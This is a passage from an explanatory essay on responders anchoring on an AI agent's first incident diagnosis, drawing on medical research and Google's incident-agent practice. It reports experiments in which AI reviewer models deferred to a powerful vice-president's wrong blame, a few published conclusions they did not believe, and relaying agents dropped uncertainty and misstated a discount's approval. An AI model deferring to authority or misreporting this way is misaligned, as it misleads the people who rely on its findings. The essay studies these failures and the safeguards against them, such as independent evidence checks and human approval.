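These are practitioners' opinions on the website of a company that sells incident training, but their point about the time reading takes is plausible. An engineer with a 20-minute rollback waiting for approval may skip four paragraphs of argument and read only the recommendation. Google's alert tool requires less reading. It has about two minutes to gather facts before the alert reaches a person, and it links each finding to its source.

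However, naming the agent as the source may not make responders more sceptical. In Sánchez's review, wrong advice misled physicians about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to an AI. Labelling the diagnosis "not checked" probably helps more than naming the agent.

### Testing before an expensive action

At 02:16, before deciding on the rollback, the engineer spends a minute comparing the time of the first errors with the time of the deployment. The plant experiments indirectly support checking first, since the students who caught the wrong diagnosis had generally checked earlier diagnoses more thoroughly. However, those students may also have been more careful people.

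Google uses AI to give its on-call engineers one credible lead on the cause of an incident, with steps for verifying it and links to the data. In A/B tests comparing incidents with and without this feature, it reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. This is good evidence that an AI's early diagnosis can help during real outages, and few companies have enough incidents to run such a test.

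But an average can hide the harm from wrong leads. If 80% of the leads were right and shortened incidents by 20%, while the rest were wrong and lengthened them by 30%, the average saving would still be 10%. (This breakdown is invented and assumes the incidents would otherwise take equally long.) The test also can't show whether engineers followed the verification steps or whether those steps made any difference.

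Google and Long disagree about whether an agent should act on its diagnosis. Long favours giving agents read-only access during incidents because any permission powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous. Long also thinks responders are already confused enough and shouldn't have to undo a bizarre decision that an AI carried out at machine speed.

Google lets its incident agent, AI Operator, fix minor incidents on its own but requires human approval for critical operations. A separate system first checks each action, for instance by confirming there is enough spare capacity, and engineers can halt all the agents at once. Google argues that agents that only advise can't keep up with the amount of code AI now helps to write.

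Those safeguards address Long's worry about dangerous actions better than they address anchoring. The shop's rollback would do no damage, so it could pass every safety check and still waste 20 minutes. Whoever approves it has to check both that the action is safe and that the diagnosis is right.

### Deciding in advance what would reopen the question

At 02:17 the engineer suspects a fault in one zone and writes: "Errors should stop once traffic has moved and stay away for five minutes. If not, we start again." The rule applies to the engineer's own theory as well as the agent's. Waiting five minutes makes it less likely that the engineer will mistake a brief recovery, like the one a restart would produce, for a fix.

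Such a rule matters more when the evidence is less clear. Suppose the clocks were too unreliable to compare times and the other zones had no room for more traffic. By the earlier ratios, seeing errors in only one zone would lower the odds that the deployment was the cause from 4:1 to 4:5, or a 44% probability. Rolling back would then be defensible. If the shop can roll back one zone at a time, the engineer should start with the failing zone, which would take about seven minutes instead of 20. The engineer could write down beforehand that the rollback stops if errors persist there.

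Doctors have tried checklists and scheduled pauses, called diagnostic time-outs, for the same purpose, with mixed results. General reminders to think again have done worst.

O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned doctors and medical students to solve ten tricky cases with or without SLOW, a prompt to consider whether they were sure, what information was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case was. Participants solved an average of 2.8 cases with the prompt and 3.1 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Doctors who used the prompt in separate interviews liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful.

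The online trial could have missed a modest benefit because only 76 people, about a quarter of those who started, gave usable answers. But *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* also found that telling doctors to slow down had not made them more accurate.

Time-outs in real clinics have shown slightly more promise. *Implementation of diagnostic pauses in the ambulatory setting* describes a pilot in which clinicians responded to 82 of 135 alerts asking them to reconsider a diagnosis, and 13% of the alerts led them to do something new. Garber, Lam and colleagues tested a five-step time-out along with a risk score and a patient questionnaire in *An EHR-Integrated Intervention to Prevent Diagnostic Errors in Acute Care*. They compared 339 hospital cases from before the change with 336 from after it, and the overall fall in diagnostic errors was not statistically significant.

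Harmful errors did fall among high-risk patients, but the researchers looked at that group only after the fact, and the pandemic had disrupted the hospital in the meantime. A time-out can also be slow. The one that Walayat, Chaucer and colleagues (2021) tested in *Diagnostic Reboot* averaged 21 minutes, longer than the shop's rollback, and they used it on only seven patients.

When results for many kinds of reasoning aid are pooled, the benefit is clearer but small. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) covered 29 studies with 2,732 participants. Excluding three studies that included training with the tool, the average improvement was a fifth of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with such a tool would do better than about 58% of people without one.

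Diagnostic aids seem to work better when they direct attention to something specific. According to *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, doctors made fewer errors reading heart traces and recognising faulty heart valves when they used a checklist to verify their answer. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* reports that a list of possible diseases improved accuracy only when the right disease was on it, and that doctors with the list did not gather different information. Likewise, pausing to reflect on the deployment helps an engineer little unless it leads them to open the graph by zone.

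The shop's rule follows a suggestion in *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, a review of missed chest diseases. The review considers awareness of bias a weak defence, because bias takes effect when the doctor thinks the case is settled. It proposes a time-out whenever a treatment doesn't have the expected effect. If a patient doesn't improve on asthma medicine, for instance, the doctor should ask whether the patient has asthma before adding another drug. This proposal is an argument, not a trial result, but a failed rollback is the same kind of event as a failed treatment and is hard to miss.

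### Bringing in someone who has not seen the diagnosis

Customers have been able to pay since 02:19, but at 02:24 the zone is still broken. The engineer calls a network specialist and says, "Checkout was failing in one zone. Could you look at it before you read the chat?" Ten minutes later the specialist reports that packets are going missing between that zone and the database.

The case for bringing in someone with a fresh view comes mostly from accounts of past accidents, such as those in *Behind Human Error*. The review of emergency medicine found that second opinions had varying effects, while systematic cross-checks between physicians were associated with fewer adverse events. Second opinions may vary in effect because a doctor who reads a colleague's conclusion first no longer has a fresh view. Better evidence may come from a "Diagnostic Cross-Check" for hospital patients, which 15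 American academic medical centres planned to start in October 2025, according to WashU's *Hospitalists take next steps to Implement Diagnostic Accuracy Improvements*.

A small company may have nobody else to wake, so it may be tempted to use a second AI agent instead. That agent may share the first agent's mistakes or copy people's theories. It may also not look at the evidence at all, as an experiment published in October 2026 found.

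### AI reviewers and a vice-president's mistake

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, gave AI models an invented outage to review that was almost the reverse of the checkout incident. A payment system had been down for 47 minutes because a deployment cut its connection pool from 200 connections to 20. A reporter wrongly blamed an outside supplier. Five records were available, including logs showing that the company's own errors began about two minutes before the supplier's.

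All the participants were AI models, including the reporter, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave. Ten models acted as reviewers in four roles, such as reliability engineer and lawyer. Each reviewer wrote a private opinion, could then open up to two records, wrote a second private opinion and published an official cause. The reviewer had 30 simulated minutes to close the case, and opening a restricted record took 20 of them.

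The researchers ran the review 480 times and varied who the reporter was. The vice-president controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings, and opening restricted records could also hurt the reviewer's career.

| Who blamed the supplier | Reviewer opened relevant evidence | Reviewer officially blamed the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president with power over the reviewer | 94 of 120 | 24 of 120 |
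| Senior lawyer | 111 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| Intern | 117 of 120 | 2 of 120 |
| Reporter with no stated position | 116 of 120 | 5 of 120 |

In the 42 runs where the reviewer opened no relevant record, its private conclusion was always wrong, and it officially blamed the supplier 37 times. In the 438 runs where it opened one, it blamed the supplier only twice, though its private conclusion was still wrong in 18.5% of them. The reviewers chose whether to look, so differences between models may explain part of this gap. Four of the ten models never blamed the supplier.

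Only three of the 480 reviewers published something they did not privately believe. The models looked at less evidence and came to believe the vice-president's mistake, rather than knowingly repeating it to please a superior.

A smaller experiment with 48 runs separated the effect of the title from the effect of power over the reviewer. Power raised errors by 25 percentage points, just short of statistical significance, while the title alone did not raise them. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and two of the three models had already proved easy to sway.

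Ma and colleagues then added an independent check of the evidence before the reviewer could file an official cause. In 20 new runs with one model, the reviewer never blamed the supplier. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as about 16%, but the remedy makes sense. If the shop uses a second agent, that agent should reject any verdict that doesn't cite a discriminating test. Asking the agent "Do you agree that the deployment caused this?" would be a poor check, especially if the question came from the head of engineering.

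### Handing over the evidence

Doubt also tends to disappear when one agent summarises another's work. In a separate experiment by Ma and colleagues, a finance manager said in a meeting that they were personally inclined to support a discount, which a committee still had to approve. AI agents relayed this through summaries and sales records to an email to the customer. Of 146 first summaries, 137 left out how tentative the manager had been. In 38 of 150 runs, the email misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval.

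When two of the records disagreed, the next agent chose the more definite version in 41 of 50 runs and never pointed out the contradiction. The sales record had a status field with only four options, none of which fitted. An incident ticket with a "Root cause" field can lead to the same mistake unless "not confirmed" is an option. Adding fields may not be enough, though. When the sales record had extra fields, there were 12 misleading emails in 30 runs, compared with nine without them.

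These agents were handling a discount, not an outage, and people may summarise differently. The anaesthesia trial also found no effect from how doctors framed a handover. But writing down the evidence takes only a minute or two, so the engineer could leave notes at 02:50 for the next shift.

| | Handover |
|---|---|
| Seen | Errors from 01:55 in one zone only; none for customers since 02:19 |
| Done | Moved all traffic out of that zone |
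| Suspected | Network fault; the specialist found missing packets |
| Unlikely | The 01:58 deployment, because errors began earlier and stayed in one zone |
| Not checked | The database's own record of query times |

When AI Operator can't find a cause, it gives the human responder its entire investigation history. This saves them from starting again, but the history can be long, and it contains only what the agent examined. Allspaw raises a similar concern about timelines that AI writes after an incident, asking which data the AI dismissed as unimportant. The "Not checked" row is meant to record some of these omissions.

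### Losing the practice

The engineer at 02:14 needs to know that errors in a single zone are evidence against a faulty deployment. People learn such things partly by investigating ordinary incidents, which agents increasingly handle. *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* (Kalache, 2026) applies Lisanne Bainbridge's argument about industrial automation, from *Ironies of Automation* (1983), to incident response. Bainbridge argued that automation takes over the routine work that gives operators practice but leaves them responsible when something abnormal happens, so they need more skill and training than before.

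Kalache predicts that AI will shorten most incidents but make the complex ones take much longer. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* says that responders who join after the AI has investigated may lack the context to judge its findings, yet remain accountable for the decision. In *The Ironies of AI²*, a conference talk for reliability engineers, Reed (2026) also applies the ironies of automation to AI in incidents.

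Papapanagiotou and colleagues, by contrast, call it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual intervention skills that can't keep up with the scale of Google's systems. They say engineers should instead design the limits agents work within and prepare the data for testing them.

They are probably right that few engineers need to practise typing the commands that move traffic. But engineers still need to be able to recognise a wrong diagnosis, because Google's design relies on people to approve critical actions and take over when AI Operator is stuck. Nobody has measured how fast on-call engineers lose that skill, so Kalache's prediction remains a guess. He also works for Rootly, which sells incident tools and helped build a training simulator.

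Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on work and simulation. Besides running drills, the shop could have engineers handle one routine incident in ten without the agent's diagnosis. If the agent saves about ten minutes per incident, as in the earlier example, this would add about one minute to the average incident. The shop could also use these incidents to measure how the engineers do without AI.

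### Signs of anchoring in the record

After an incident, the chat and the logs of which graphs people opened can contain signs that the team anchored on the first diagnosis, but each sign also has innocent explanations.

| Sign in the record | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| "Agent suspects the deployment" becomes "the deployment" with no test in between | Someone tested it and didn't say so |
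| Every query concerns the suspected component | The team had already ruled out the others |
| Someone repeats a failed remedy | The first attempt really was incomplete |
| Each contradictory finding gets its own excuse, such as a bad clock and then a backlog | Some contradictory signs are false alarms |
| The time set for reopening the diagnosis passes without comment | Everyone was busy restoring service |
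| New arrivals agree without opening anything | They trusted a test that a colleague had described |

Several signs together are more convincing than one. Closing a case quickly doesn't mean the diagnosis is right. In the outage review by Ma and colleagues, the reviewers facing the powerful vice-president closed their cases fastest, in about 36 simulated minutes compared with 43 or 44 for the other reviewers, and were wrong most often.

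Google has built a tool that uses chat messages, notes and commands to reconstruct what responders did and which hypotheses they considered. The tool makes it practical to look for such signs in hundreds of incidents, but it can't recover an idea that nobody wrote down. Reviewers should check its timeline against the original messages, particularly for findings that contradicted the diagnosis.

Reviews should also include incidents in which the agent was right. Suppose engineers acted without a discriminating test in 12 of the 20 incidents where the agent was wrong and 48 of the 80 where it was right. Both rates are 60%, so the engineers were no more careful when the agent was wrong. A review of only the 20 incidents where the agent was wrong would miss 48 of the 60 in which engineers skipped the test.
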